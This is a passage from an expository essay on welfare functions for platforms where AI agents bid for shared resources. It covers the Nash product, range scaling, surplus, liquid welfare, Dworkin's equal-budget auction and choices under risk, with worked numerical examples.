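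At other values of γ, the units still matter. If Chen's agent used a scale a hundred times larger, the option ranked highest by the function with γ = 0.5 would change from B to C.

This gives a prioritarian a practical reason to choose γ = 1, but it is an odd reason because the platform can calculate the ranking without knowing who is worse off, which is what prioritarians care about. If each person's welfare is measured in its own unit, nobody knows whether Ana at 100 is better off than Chen at 4. To justify the ranking as priority for the worse off, the platform would still need to compare people's welfare levels.

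### The Nash product

Often there is no meaningful zero of welfare, but there is a clear answer to what happens if people fail to agree. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, uses this fallback as the zero. The welfare function is then the product of everyone's gains over their fallbacks, d₁ to dₙ:

W = (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, can barter goods but have no money. The bargain with the largest product of their gains has Bill give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56. If we multiply Jack's numbers by ten, the products become 600 and 560, so the ball still goes to Jack. A utilitarian who added up the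 raw numbers would switch from letting Bill keep the ball to giving it to Jack, because the total would now be 62 if Jack got it and 54 if Bill kept it.

Nash derived the product from a few conditions on the solution, besides requiring that each person's choice of units make no difference:

- No other available bargain is better for both people.
- If the possible gains are symmetrical, both people gain equally. This represents equal bargaining skill.
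- If some bargains become unavailable but the solution remains possible, it is still the solution.

The proof starts with the bargain that has the largest product, and we choose each person's units so that both gain exactly 1 from it. No available bargain can then have gains that total more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that bargain, and otherwise the original one, would have a product above the maximum of 1, and lotteries count as bargains here. All the available bargains therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which no total is above 2. The solution for that larger set must give the two people equal gains, and the best equal bargain gives each of them 1. This bargain is also available in the real set, so by the last condition it is the solution there too.

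Others have extended the rule to larger groups. If Ana, Ben and Chen all have a fallback of zero, their gains are the numbers in our original table, and B has the largest product of gains.

### What the product has in its favour

Nash asked what two rational bargainers should expect to get, which may not be what is fair. The economist Ken Binmore doubted that Nash's conditions make sense as rules for a fair arbitrator. Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, shares this doubt but defends the product of the bargainers' gains on other grounds.

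The defence relies on a weak test of justice. An option fails the test if, under another option, the better-off person gains more and the worse-off person gains more, even if the two people have swapped places. Utilitarians and supporters of maximin can both accept this test. Suppose an arbitrator who doesn't know how Ana's and Chen's units compare must choose between gains of (8, 2) and (4, 5), with Ana's gain first. The products of the gains are 16 and 20. The arbitrator chooses (8, 2), and one of Chen's units turns out to be worth 1.8 of Ana's. In Ana's units, the gains are then 8 and 3.6, while the other option would have given 4 and 9. The choice fails the test because the larger gain could have been 9 instead of 8 and the smaller one 4 instead of 3.6.

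The arbitrator avoids this risk by choosing the schedule with the larger product. Changing the units or swapping the two people doesn't change which product is larger, so nothing the arbitrator later learns about units can make that choice fail. Mariotti proves that no other rule that ignores units avoids this risk. The result also holds when there are only a few options and no lotteries, as with our schedules.

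This is a strong argument for the product when comparisons are unavailable. In *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) favour it for resources such as highway priority lanes, where one driver's urgency may not be comparable with another's. They show that drivers who bid with non-tradable tokens can maximise the product under some conditions. The product also removes one incentive to exaggerate, because people can't gain priority by "naming the bigger number" (Pagano and Schlenga, 2026, *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*). But Mariotti's test applies to gains over the fallback and treats the fallback itself as given.

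### Fallbacks and bargaining power

Suppose Ana could use other machines that would give her a welfare of 60 without the platform. Her gain from the platform is now 40 under A and only 4 under B, and she would do better to leave than accept C. The product of the gains is 40 × 64 × 4 = 10,240 for A and 4 × 49 × 36 = 7,056 for B, so the platform switches to A. Chen's welfare falls from 36 to 4 because Ana has a better alternative. The platform switches once Ana's alternative is worth more than about 58. If instead only Chen had an alternative, worth more than about 32, C would have the highest product.

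Nash bargaining is a reasonable prediction of what skilled negotiators would agree to, but it is hard to accept as a standard of justice. For example, a firm's agent and a freelancer's agent might be dividing $1,000 from a joint project, with utility rising in proportion to money. If talks fail, the firm earns $600 elsewhere and the freelancer earns nothing. The product of their gains over these fallback amounts is largest when the firm gets $800 and the freelancer $200. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* traces this objection to Rawls, who complained that Nash bargaining rewards "threat advantage".

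Equal fallbacks do not remove the problem. Suppose both sides would get nothing without a deal, but the freelancer's utility is the square root of money because the first few hundred dollars matter most. The product then gives the firm about $667 and the freelancer about $333. An arbitrator who could compare their needs might well give the freelancer the larger share. Because the product does not depend on the units of utility, a platform that uses it avoids false comparisons between people but also cannot take accurate ones into account.

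Moehler (2010), in *The (Stabilized) Nash Bargaining Solution as a Principle of Distributive Justice*, proposes that everyone should reach a minimum standard of living before bargaining power counts, if there are enough resources. If the freelancer needs $300, bargaining starts from $600 and $300 and the two sides split the remaining $100, so the freelancer ends up with $350 instead of $200. Moehler's reason is that people who can't meet their basic needs have little interest in stable cooperation. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* would go further and define the fallbacks themselves as rights that equalise bargaining power.

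A platform can use a simpler version that defines everyone's fallback as receiving no hours from this platform, and values that fallback without counting machines they could use elsewhere. Ana's other machines then don't affect the score, and B comes first again. This version is better for someone judging the schedules, but a platform that wants to keep Ana as a customer still has to consider the machines she could use elsewhere.

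Whatever the fallback, if one user can't gain anything, the product is zero for every schedule, however much the others gain. And if two users fall below their fallbacks, their losses multiply to a positive number, as if both had gained. Pagano and Schlenga therefore consider only outcomes in which nobody does worse than their baseline, which in their study of group formation is being alone. They also show that efficient methods can find the best outcome when groups have at most two members, but that none is likely to exist when groups can have three.

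### Scaling everyone to a common range

Relative utilitarianism is another way to handle separate scales. It rescales each person's numbers to run from 0 to 1 before adding them, so Chen's agent could multiply its numbers by any positive number without affecting the result. Schedule A would still come first among our three.

Suppose there is a fourth option, D, under which the platform shuts down for the week and everyone's welfare is 0. Nobody would choose D, but adding it widens all three ranges. Ana's range now runs from 0 to 100 instead of 40 to 100, so her 64 under B scores 0.64 instead of 0.4. The new totals are 2.1 for A, about 2.31 for B and about 2.03 for C, so B now ranks first. D'Aspremont and Gevers report that Arrow criticized the method because adding an option that everyone considers worst can change the order of the top options.

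The flaw also makes manipulation possible. If agents can propose schedules, one can help its principal by adding an option it knows the platform will reject. Hall and colleagues give a case in which two options tie until someone changes the costs of a third. They conclude that engineers should relax independence only deliberately, for example by fixing a benchmark.

Social choice theorists now commonly say that comparisons between people are unnecessary, because a platform can escape Arrow's theorem by dropping independence instead. Baccelli replies that dropping independence reintroduces comparisons through the extra options. Range scaling, for example, compares people by how far each option lies between their own worst and best. It therefore counts a move across Ana's whole range as equal to a move across Chen's, even if Chen has much more at stake.

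The platform could address this by fixing the ends of the range in advance and using the same endpoints every week, so that new proposals could not move them. D'Aspremont and Gevers note that Arrow's criticism has less force if the scale always includes the worst outcome anyone could imagine. The platform would still have to defend treating everyone's range as equally important.

Range scaling also has an egalitarian version, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives everyone the same share of the largest gain they could have had. In an example from Mariotti, two people each get about 69% of their maximum, for gains of 0.78 and 0.69. Another available bargain would have given them 0.73 and 0.80. If the units happen to be comparable, whoever is worse off gets more under the second bargain (0.73 rather than 0.69), and so does whoever is better off (0.80 rather than 0.78). The Nash product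 never selects a bargain when another is better in both these ways.

### A procedure for designers

Hall and colleagues combine these results in a design procedure with four steps:

1. Define the possible outcomes and how each one affects each person.
2. Decide which comparisons between people are justified.
3. Set whatever the resulting function leaves open, such as weights, a fallback or an adjustment for inequality.
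4. Find the best outcome, and publish the comparisons assumed along with the function.

The weights in step 3 need not be equal. For example, an agent that represents a household of four could count four times as much as one that represents a single person.

They illustrate the procedure with the crowded grid mentioned earlier, where the operator must cut some households' solar output. Suppose one household near the substation can supply 10 kilowatts and one at the far end of the line can supply 6. Each kilowatt from the far end strains the line twice as much, so the near household's supply plus twice the far household's can't exceed 10. With these invented numbers, the three assumptions that Hall and colleagues consider lead to three different results:

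| What the operator assumes | What it does | Near household supplies | Far household supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses are comparable, and a lost kilowatt costs each household the same | Minimises the total cut | 10 | 0 |
| It can tell only which household is worse affected | Minimises the largest cut | 6 | 2 |
| Costs differ in ways it can't verify | Maximises the product of the amounts supplied | 5 | 2.5 |

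The last rule takes a complete cut as the fallback, so it never shuts a household out. The rule that minimises the total cut does shut one out here, because the line can carry more power if all of it comes from nearby.

Shilov and colleagues explain why operators often can't make the stronger assumptions. Some costs, such as the effect of irrigation on a farm's harvest, depend on complicated models. Others are personal, like the value of a traveller's time, or are reported by customers who benefit from overstating their needs.

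The procedure is useful because it makes designers state assumptions that usually stay hidden in a formula, but it can make a moral choice look like a technical one. In the solar example, minimising the largest cut protects the worse-affected household only if a lost kilowatt harms every household equally, and minimising the total cut relies on the same assumption. An operator who knows that the assumption holds can compare welfare levels and differences, but could still justify either rule or a mixture of them, and learning more about the households wouldn't settle the choice.

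Shilov and colleagues say that designers can also choose a standard of fairness first and then find out what they need to know to apply it. That order is better when the platform can investigate. A platform that wants to give priority to the worse off would have to establish what Chen's 4 stands for before using it in a formula.

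## Willingness to pay and equal budgets

Most markets record only how much money each person, or each person's AI agent, offers, so they never establish what Chen's 4 stands for. Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give for something, and the surplus from a sale is the buyer's willingness to pay minus the seller's cost. Economists often call the total surplus from all sales "welfare", although it is a sum of money.

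### Why researchers measure surplus

In the hotel example, one traveller would sell a room for anything above 20 units of currency and another would pay up to 80, so a sale creates a surplus of 60 at any price. The Pareto test couldn't rank a price of 30 against a price of 70. Measured by surplus, the two prices are equally good, because a unit of currency counts the same whichever traveller has it.

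Surplus is popular partly because bids and prices are easy to record and share a unit. When people can pay each other, any outcome with less than the maximum surplus also allows a Pareto improvement, a deal that would benefit everyone involved. For example, if the first traveller keeps the room, both travellers miss out on a sale at 50.

Studies of AI agents use the same measure. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) analyses auctions in which AI agents bid to answer a user's prompt. The highest bidder pays its bid to the platform and earns a reward that depends on the quality of its answer. Welfare here is the bidders' profits plus the platform's revenue. The payment cancels out, leaving the winner's expected reward minus its running costs. Earlier work proved that such auctions achieve at least 63% of the highest possible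 welfare even when bidders are strategic. Trivedi and colleagues raise this guarantee to about 82% for markets where a second bidder always values the prompt at half the expected top value or more.

They also assume that a user pays exactly what the answer is worth, so the user's gain is always zero. All the welfare in the 82% therefore goes to the companies behind the bidding agents and to the platform. This simplification is sensible for working out which agent should answer, but the figure doesn't measure how well the users do.

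### Winners who could compensate losers

Using surplus to measure welfare needs a further defence when some people lose and are not compensated. The economist Nicholas Kaldor offered one in 1939, in a debate over Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws, which had enriched landlords by keeping grain expensive. Roy Harrod had said that we can call repeal a gain for the whole community only if we treat the people affected as equal in some sense. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Kaldor replied that no such comparison is necessary, because a change is an improvement if the gainers could more than compensate the losers, even if they don't.

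In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) developed the idea by measuring a loss as the money that would make up for it, which avoids comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. If a firm closes, we ask how much money its customers would need to be as satisfied as before, and how much its suppliers would need to make up for earning less elsewhere. The total is the surplus the firm had created. Hicks compared people's preferences to thermometers that work on different principles, whose readings we can't combine without choosing weights. Equal weights are only one choice among many, and he complained that Alfred Marshall and Pigou had ignored how much more money matters to the poor.

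The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* sets out a dilemma for this approach. If the gainers do pay compensation, everyone is better off and the Pareto test is enough. If they don't, the losers are still worse off, and the fact that someone could have paid them does little to help. Hicks acknowledged that uncompensated progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". He urged economists to consider each reform together with a way to compensate the losers, such as a tax change, and to count any production lost as a result. But he did not think compensation was always due, because he thought no principle for when to pay it could gain general acceptance.

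This makes the defence weaker than it looks. If no compensation is paid, the test lets a $10 gain for one person outweigh a $9 loss for another, whoever they are. In effect, it gives every dollar equal weight, which Hicks criticised Marshall and Pigou for doing.

The test can also contradict itself. A change passes Hicks's version if the losers could not have paid the gainers enough to forgo it. Suppose a treatment programme has one place left. A poor patient has only $3,000 but would need $15,000 to give up the place, while a rich patient would pay $10,000 to get it and accept $10,000 to give it up. If the poor patient has the place, moving it to the rich patient passes, because $3,000 is too little to prevent the move. If the rich patient has it, moving it to the poor patient also passes, because the $10,000 the rich patient would pay to keep it is less than the $15,000 the poor patient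 would want. Neither move passes Kaldor's version. Hicks's version can contradict itself over cheap goods too, because people often want more money to give something up than they would have paid to get it.

### When the richer bidder wins

Measuring welfare by surplus also favours people with more money, even in small purchases. Suppose two people each bid the full amount a hotel room is worth to them. One has an income of $100,000 and bids $100, and the other has an income of $20,000 and bids $30. If welfare is the logarithm of income, the same percentage change in income matters equally to everyone. The richer person is offering 0.1% of their income and the poorer one 0.15%, so the poorer person would gain about 50% more welfare from the room than the richer one. But the richer person would win any auction that sells to the highest bidder.

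An economist may accept all of this and still let the richer person win, because taxes are a better way to help the poor. If the platform gives the room to the poorer bidder, the richer person loses something worth $100 and the poorer person gains something worth $30. Both would prefer that the richer person take the room and hand over $50. Even if a government took $100 from the richer person and lost $60 of it to administration and reduced effort, the poorer person would still get $40, which is more than the room is worth to them. And if high earners had to outbid everyone else by a wide margin in every market, they would have less reason to earn, just as they would under a higher income tax. The rooms would also still go to people who are willing to pay less for them.

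This argument is strong where a government does redistribute. But a platform can't levy taxes, and no government adjusts them after each booking. Wight (2017), in *The Ethics Behind Efficiency*, argues that the Kaldor–Hicks test is ethically acceptable only in a society with basic institutions of justice, transparency and accountability. AI agents can also trade across borders, so the winner's taxes may never reach the loser. The loser also can't expect to win next time if the other bidders are usually richer.

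The platform could instead weight the bids. Under logarithmic utility, a dollar is worth five times as much to someone with a fifth of the income, so the platform would multiply the poorer person's $30 by five and compare 150 with the richer person's 100. A prioritarian would use a larger multiplier. Some forms of cost–benefit analysis, which governments use to appraise projects, weight willingness to pay this way.

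Weighting is hard to apply inside a market. The platform has to know people's incomes, and agents have a reason to understate them. The poorer winner could also resell the room to the richer bidder for $60, which both would prefer, and people on low incomes would soon be bidding for rooms just to resell them. Weighted bids therefore suit goods that buyers can't resell, such as a medical appointment. For ordinary goods in a country with working taxes, the tax argument is stronger. A researcher can still use weights to score a market with unweighted bids, and should when the bidders' incomes differ a lot and nobody will compensate the losers.

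### A pricing experiment

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) reports an experiment whose result looks good or bad depending on the welfare function. Dubé and Misra worked with ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment company, to offer new business customers randomly chosen monthly prices. They used the results to train a machine-learning model to predict how each customer would respond to a price, given features such as location and the type of job on offer. They then used the model to calculate the most profitable single price, $327, and the most profitable price for each customer. In a second experiment with new customers, sales and revenue were close to the model's predictions.

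They estimate that personalised prices raise profit by 19% compared with the best single price. Consumer surplus, meaning customers' willingness to pay minus what they pay, falls by 25%, from about $95 to $71 per customer. Although 63% of the customers get a price below $327, total consumer surplus falls because the customers willing to pay the most lose a great deal.

Dubé and Misra also scored the customers' surplus with functions from the Atkinson family. The table gives their results in terms of our priority parameter γ. ZipRecruiter capped personalised prices at $499 and tested them against a single price of $249, so the table includes both.

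| γ | Best personalised prices vs $327 | Capped personalised prices vs $327 | Capped personalised prices vs $249 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −25% | −2% | −11% |
| 1 | +1% | +17% | −1% |
| 2 | +39% | +49% | +15% |

In the first comparison, personalised pricing is the better policy when γ is above 0.94. The baseline matters as much as γ. At γ = 1, the capped prices are much better than the $327 baseline but slightly worse than the $249 one.

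The formula behind these scores takes each customer's surplus in dollars as its input, so the scores are not yet a prioritarian judgement. A customer with a small surplus may be a rich firm that has little use for ZipRecruiter. Some evidence suggests that the lower prices went to weaker businesses. The customers with the highest willingness to pay tended to have about 20 employees, and the others about 10. But a firm's size is a poor guide to how well its owner's life is going. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, cites the study while arguing that personalised prices can help people on low incomes. That may be true, but the study doesn't establish it because the customers it examined were firms.

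Judging the policy requires different facts under each definition. Someone who maximises total surplus already has enough information and would reject the best personalised prices, because customers lose more than ZipRecruiter gains. A utilitarian would also need to know how much a dollar is worth to the people who gain or lose, including the firms' owners and staff and ZipRecruiter's shareholders. Someone applying maximin would need to identify the worst-off person the policy affects, who could well be a jobseeker and so not in the data. A prioritarian would need to know everyone's level of welfare, measured from a meaningful zero.

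The Nash product requires the least information about what a dollar is worth to each firm. A customer's surplus is already its gain over the fallback of not subscribing. If an extra dollar has a constant value to each firm over this range of prices, differences in that value between firms cancel out, and the row for γ = 1 ranks the policies by the product of the customers' gains. This product is higher under the best personalised prices than under the uniform price of $327, and including ZipRecruiter's own gain strengthens that result.

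### Liquid welfare

The poor patient in the treatment example wants the place more than $3,000 can express. Auction theorists face this problem whenever bidders have budgets. Dobzinski and Paes Leme (2013), in *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets*, explain that if n bidders have limited budgets, no auction that makes honest bidding worthwhile can guarantee more than 1/n of the highest possible total value. Giving the item to a random bidder for free does just as well. They therefore propose a more achievable target, called liquid welfare:

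W = min(v₁, B₁) + min(v₂, B₂) + … + min(vₙ, Bₙ)

Here vᵢ is what the outcome is worth to person i in money, and Bᵢ is that person's budget. Each person contributes the lower of the two amounts, so the total is the most revenue that a seller who knew every value and budget could collect. For a divisible good and publicly known budgets, Dobzinski and Paes Leme describe two auctions that always reach at least half of the highest possible liquid welfare, and prove that no auction with honest bidding can guarantee more than three quarters.

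*Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis, 2026) describes liquid welfare as now the standard measure for auctions with budgets. This measure matters for AI agents because advertisers already delegate their bidding to software, and the main instruction they give it is a budget. The paper cites industry data that more than 70% of advertisers on platforms such as Google depend on these tools. It studies bidding programs that have learned from experience until none could have done better on average by switching to one fixed strategy. Under standard assumptions, first-price auctions for several items then reach at least 46% of the highest possible liquid welfare, and a common auction for advertising slots reaches at least 39%.

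Suppose the place in the treatment programme is worth $15,000 to the poor patient and $10,000 to the rich one, who can afford to pay that much. The sum of values is higher if the poor patient gets the place, but liquid welfare is higher if the rich one does, because it counts the poor patient's benefit as only $3,000. Dobzinski and Paes Leme also warn that it would be "morally repugnant" to favour people by their ability to pay when allocating hospital beds. They defend the measure for markets like internet advertising, where participants who bring more money keep the market healthy.

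That defence is reasonable for companies, whose budgets usually reflect a business plan. A consumer's budget may reflect poverty or caution about the software. Someone who doesn't trust a new AI agent might limit it to $50 when it shops for something worth $500 to them. Neither kind of limit measures how much the person would benefit, so a high score for liquid welfare in a consumer market mainly shows that the market put the available money to use.

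### Dworkin's auction

All these measures take people's money as given. In a two-part 1981 article, Ronald Dworkin asked how bidding would work if everyone started with the same amount. He imagined shipwreck survivors dividing an island's resources. Each gets the same number of clamshells to use as money, and an auctioneer adjusts the prices and the lots until everything sells and nobody wants to run the auction again.

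The result passes what Dworkin called the envy test, because no one would swap their bundle of goods for anyone else's. The test concerns what people would choose, not how they feel. Everyone had the same budget and faced the same prices, so anyone who preferred another person's bundle could have bought it. Economists call the outcome an equal-budget equilibrium, and it is Pareto optimal if the market is perfectly competitive. Giving everyone an identical share of everything would also pass the envy test, but people with different tastes would then want to trade.

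ZipRecruiter's personalised prices fail the test because a firm that pays $400 would prefer to pay the $200 that another firm pays for the same service. Dubé and Misra point out that only a single price would pass in their setting, although it could reduce both the number of customers and consumer surplus.

In the hotel auction, a $100 bid may show only that the bidder is rich. On the island, everyone has the same budget, so a survivor who bids high for one plot has to give up other things, and the plot's price reflects how much the other survivors wanted it. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) explains that Dworkin wanted people's shares to depend on their ambitions, such as whether they choose to save or spend, and not on differences in their natural endowments.

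Tomašev and colleagues propose a version of this for AI agents. A platform would give every user the same amount of a virtual currency, and their agents would use it to bid for shared resources such as computing power, private datasets and priority in a queue. The AI agents would not be for sale. Ideally, each bid would reflect how strongly the user wants the resource, and a large bid might need the user's approval. The platform could issue more currency at intervals so that the division of resources follows users' changing priorities.

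### Two users and two machines

Suppose a platform has a fast machine and a slow one, and can divide the time on each between two users in any proportion. All the time on the fast machine is worth 8 to user 1 and 5 to user 2. All the time on the slow machine is worth 6 to user 1 and only 1 to user 2, whose software barely runs on it. Assume that each user's value for a machine is proportional to the time they get on it and, for now, that the two users' values can be compared.

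| Rule | User 1 | User 2 | Sum | Who envies the other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 14 | 0 | 14 | User 2 |
| Maximin | 5.14 | 5.14 | 10.29 | User 1 |
| Half of each machine | 7 | 3 | 10 | Nobody |
| Equal budgets | 7 | 4.375 | 11.375 | Nobody |
| Budgets of 3 to 1 | 10.5 | 2.19 | 12.69 | User 2 |

Maximising total welfare gives both machines to user 1, who gets more from each than user 2 does. Maximin gives user 2 the whole fast machine and a seventh of the slow one. This equalises their welfare, but user 1 would much rather have user 2's bundle, which user 1 values at 8.86.

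With equal budgets, each user receives 100 credits that are worthless outside the platform. The market clears when the fast machine costs about 114 credits and the slow one about 86. User 2 spends all 100 credits on seven eighths of the fast machine. User 1 buys the slow machine and the remaining eighth of the fast one. Compared with giving each user half of each machine, user 2 gains 1.375 and user 1 loses nothing.

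If user 1 has 150 credits and user 2 has 50, the prices in this example stay the same, and user 1 buys more of the fast machine.

The budgets act as welfare weights, because the market ends up maximising this function:

W = B₁ log u₁ + B₂ log u₂

If 1% of the fast machine moves from user 2 to user 1, user 1 gains 0.08 and user 2 loses 0.05. At the equal-budget outcome, each amount is about 1.14% of that user's welfare. The function counts equal percentage changes equally when the budgets are equal, so no small move in either direction improves the score. At the outcome with budgets of 3 to 1, the same move would raise user 1's welfare by about 0.76% and lower user 2's by about 2.29%. The market stops there because user 2's percentage loss is three times user 1's gain, and user 1's percentage changes now count three times as much.

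The equal-budget market therefore produces the same outcome as maximising the Nash product with a fallback of no machine time, or the prioritarian function at γ = 1. This holds only if doubling someone's bundle doubles its value to them. Otherwise the market outcome still passes the envy test but may not maximise the product.

A platform thus chooses a welfare function whether it gives everyone equal credits or charges real money, even if it never writes that function down. If it charges real money, people's wealth helps determine how much weight each person's welfare gets.

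### Where equal budgets are not enough

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid more effectively, so users with equal credits may still get unequal results. The example shows two ways this can happen.

Suppose user 1's agent falsely reports that the slow machine is worth only 2 to its user. Demand for that machine appears weaker, so its price falls to 40 credits and user 1 can afford more of the fast one. User 1 ends up with 9 instead of 7, and user 2 with 3.125 instead of 4.375. But user 2 can't fall below 3, whatever user 1's agent reports, because the two machines together cost 200 credits, so user 2's 100 credits can always buy half of each.

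An incompetent agent can do more harm to its own user. If user 2's agent wrongly treats the two machines as equally useful, each machine costs 100 credits, user 1 takes the fast one, and user 2 gets the slow one, with a welfare of 1. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the envy test could apply to the agents acting for the users. This allocation would pass that test because user 2's agent values the bundles equally, though user 2 certainly would not. So a platform should test for envy by asking the users, at least in a sample of cases. It could also calculate the prices and purchases itself from each user's stated values. Agents would then not need to be skilled at bidding, but the platform would still need an accurate account of what each user wants.

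Unequal needs are harder to fix. In the earlier example, where Ana gets three times as much welfare as Chen from the same number of hours, equal budgets give them 50 hours each, and neither envies the other's hours. Chen's complaint is about how little welfare those hours produce, which the envy test can't detect.

Dworkin's answer was to imagine people with equal resources buying insurance against disabilities before they know who will have them, and then to tax and compensate people accordingly. Course notes from Pomona College raise the worry that the average policy might not pay enough to meet a disabled person's needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deeper problem that the economist John Roemer found. People who want the highest expected welfare buy insurance that pays out when money would do them the most good. If a disability makes money less useful to them, they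 will choose insurance that leaves them with less money when they are disabled.

The same thing happens with computing time. Someone with an equal chance of being Ana or Chen who wanted the highest average welfare would choose the utilitarian division, which gives Ana 90 hours and Chen 10. The insurance would therefore take away 40 of Chen's 50 hours. Chen would get more than 50 only if insurance buyers were more cautious than someone who values welfare by its logarithm. Insurance works much better for needs that make a resource more useful. If Chen had an urgent medical analysis to run and gained more from each hour than Ana did, the same reasoning would give Chen most of the hours. A platform could therefore give extra credits for urgent or demanding jobs, but it would need a separate minimum guarantee for people who benefit too little from resources.

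The budgets must also stay equal. If user 1 opens a second account under a false name and collects another 100 credits, user 1's welfare rises to 9.33 and user 2's falls to 2.92. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human, such as an iris scan or confirmation by people the system has already verified.

Whether users should be able to exchange credits for money is a harder question. If rich users can buy credits, the market moves back towards weighting people by wealth. But a poor user who sells 50 credits presumably needs the cash more than the machine time, and a ban would block a trade that both sides want. The tax argument applies here too, and its force depends on what the credits buy. Banning sales makes sense if the credits exist to secure something everyone should have, such as access to a public service, but less so if they buy spare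 time on a fast machine.

An auction also counts only those who take part, which leaves out people without AI agents. If user 2 sends no agent, nobody bids against user 1, who can take both machines. The result is (14, 0), the same as under the highest sum, even though every participant had an equal budget. The platform could offer user 2 a basic agent, but some people won't want one. It could instead reserve half of each machine for user 2 to use without bidding. That gives user 2 a welfare of 3, which is less than a good agent would have achieved, but the platform doesn't need to know what user 2 wants.

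## Chance, repeated trades and whole lives

Our comparisons have mostly covered a single week with known results. But a coin toss may decide who gets a hotel room, the traveller who loses may win next time, and either traveller may be rich or desperate for reasons that don't appear in the platform's data. Taking these possibilities into account can change which outcome a welfare function ranks first.

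### A coin toss for the last room

Suppose the last room is worth 4 units of welfare to either Ana or Ben. The platform can give it to Ana outright or toss a fair coin for it. Either way, one gets 4 and the other gets 0, so the total is 4 and a utilitarian is indifferent. Diamond (1967) objected in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* that the toss is better because it gives both people a fair chance.

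The objection also applies to maximin and the sum of square roots if we score final results, because the result is (4, 0) or (0, 4) with or without the toss. We can rank the toss higher by scoring people's prospects instead. Ana and Ben each expect 2 from the toss, and both rules rank (2, 2) above (4, 0). But this conflicts with Harsanyi's premise that the platform should follow expected utility theory. Under that theory, if the platform doesn't mind which of them gets the room, an even chance of two equally good results must be exactly as good as either one.

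The philosopher John Broome defends the premise by questioning the welfare numbers. If it is better for Ben to lose a fair toss than to be passed over, then Ben's welfare after losing shouldn't be 0. If a loser's welfare is 0.5 instead, the total is 4.5 with the toss and 4 without it, so even a utilitarian would toss the coin. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, adds that having had a chance of winning is a fact about one person's life, so we can count it without taking a view on inequality. Broome's reply works if people value the chance itself, but it is less convincing if Ben never learns about the toss. And if we may adjust the numbers whenever a verdict seems unfair, no example could count against adding up welfare.

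Scoring prospects also gives the platform a reason to keep tossing. Once Ana has won, a second toss would restore equal prospects, and after that a third would do the same. Fleurbaey reports that the economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answer this problem by calculating prospects at one relevant time and letting later decisions depend on what has already happened. A platform could do this by fixing the odds when requests close and treating the first toss as final.

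### Prospects or results

A coin toss for one room doesn't change the total. The choice is harder when a gamble raises it. Suppose Ana and Ben can have a welfare of 25 each for certain, or an even chance of (64, 0) or (0, 64). Each expects 32 from the gamble, so both want it, and the sum ranks it first by 64 to 50. A prioritarian who adds square roots can reach either answer:

| Method | Sure (25, 25) | Gamble |
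|---|---|---|
| Ex ante: add the roots of people's expected welfare | 10 | **11.3** |
| Ex post: score each possible result, then average the scores | **10** | 8 |

Maximin's result differs between the two methods in the same way, since the gamble has a minimum of 32 ex ante and 0 ex post. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, stress that both methods apply at the moment of choice, so "ex post" doesn't mean waiting to see what happens. They ask whether a policymaker should focus on "the equality of prospects or the prospects for equality". For example, a new vaccine may help most people and kill a few who react badly. An ex ante egalitarian is reassured if everyone faces the same risk, while an ex post egalitarian points out that some people will certainly die.

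As in the example of drawing names from a hat, the argument for the ex ante method is that a platform that refuses the gamble overrules everyone it serves. The argument for the ex post method is that the square-root rule ranks (25, 25) above both (64, 0) and (0, 64). Fleurbaey imagines an all-knowing adviser who shares our values. This adviser would tell the platform to refuse the gamble whether the coin was going to land heads or tails, so the platform can work out the advice without knowing how the coin will land.

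In a more serious example from Fleurbaey, climate change will either help people at extreme latitudes and harm those at low latitudes, or do the reverse. Either way, the final distribution of welfare will be much worse. But if nobody's expected welfare falls, the ex ante method treats the change as harmless.

Adler and Sanchirico favour the ex post method, even though they show that any function that gives weight to equality will, if applied ex post, sometimes reject an option that gives everyone better prospects. Defenders of the method usually reply that people's expected welfare leaves out the inequality that a gamble will produce.

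That reply fails when a gamble produces no inequality. Suppose one coin toss gives Ana and Ben either 64 each or 0 each. Each again expects 32, but the ex post square-root score is still 8, so the prioritarian still refuses the gamble. According to Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014), anyone who wants to be more egalitarian than Harsanyi's theorem allows must choose between "irrationality and paternalism".

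Fleurbaey proposes a compromise, which is to convert each possible result into the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then average those levels. With square roots, (64, 0) is as good as 16 each, so the first gamble is worth 16 and the platform chooses the sure 25. The shared gamble gives everyone 64 or 0, which is worth 32 on average, so the platform accepts it.

The drawback is that people who aren't affected can change the answer. Suppose only Ana faces a choice, between a sure 25 and a gamble with an even chance of 64 or 0. If she is the only user, the platform lets her gamble. If Ben has 25 whatever happens, the gamble scores 24.25 and the sure option 25, so the platform stops her. If Ben has 0, the gamble scores 8 and the sure option 6.25, so she can go ahead. Fleurbaey acknowledges that we might even have to consider the welfare of people who have died.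 In a large population, one person's gamble also barely changes the overall level, so the compromise gives almost the same answers as the ordinary ex post method.

The conflict disappears if the winner can compensate the loser without waste. Ana's and Ben's AI agents could agree to this before the toss, and both users would end up with 32. Where compensation is impossible, the platform's decision should depend on the stakes. It has good reason to respect its users' wishes about a hotel room, but also to refuse a gamble that would leave one of them destitute. Most tosses on a platform will be frequent and for small stakes, so the platform can also make up for a loss by favouring the loser next time.

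### Fair each time or fair over time

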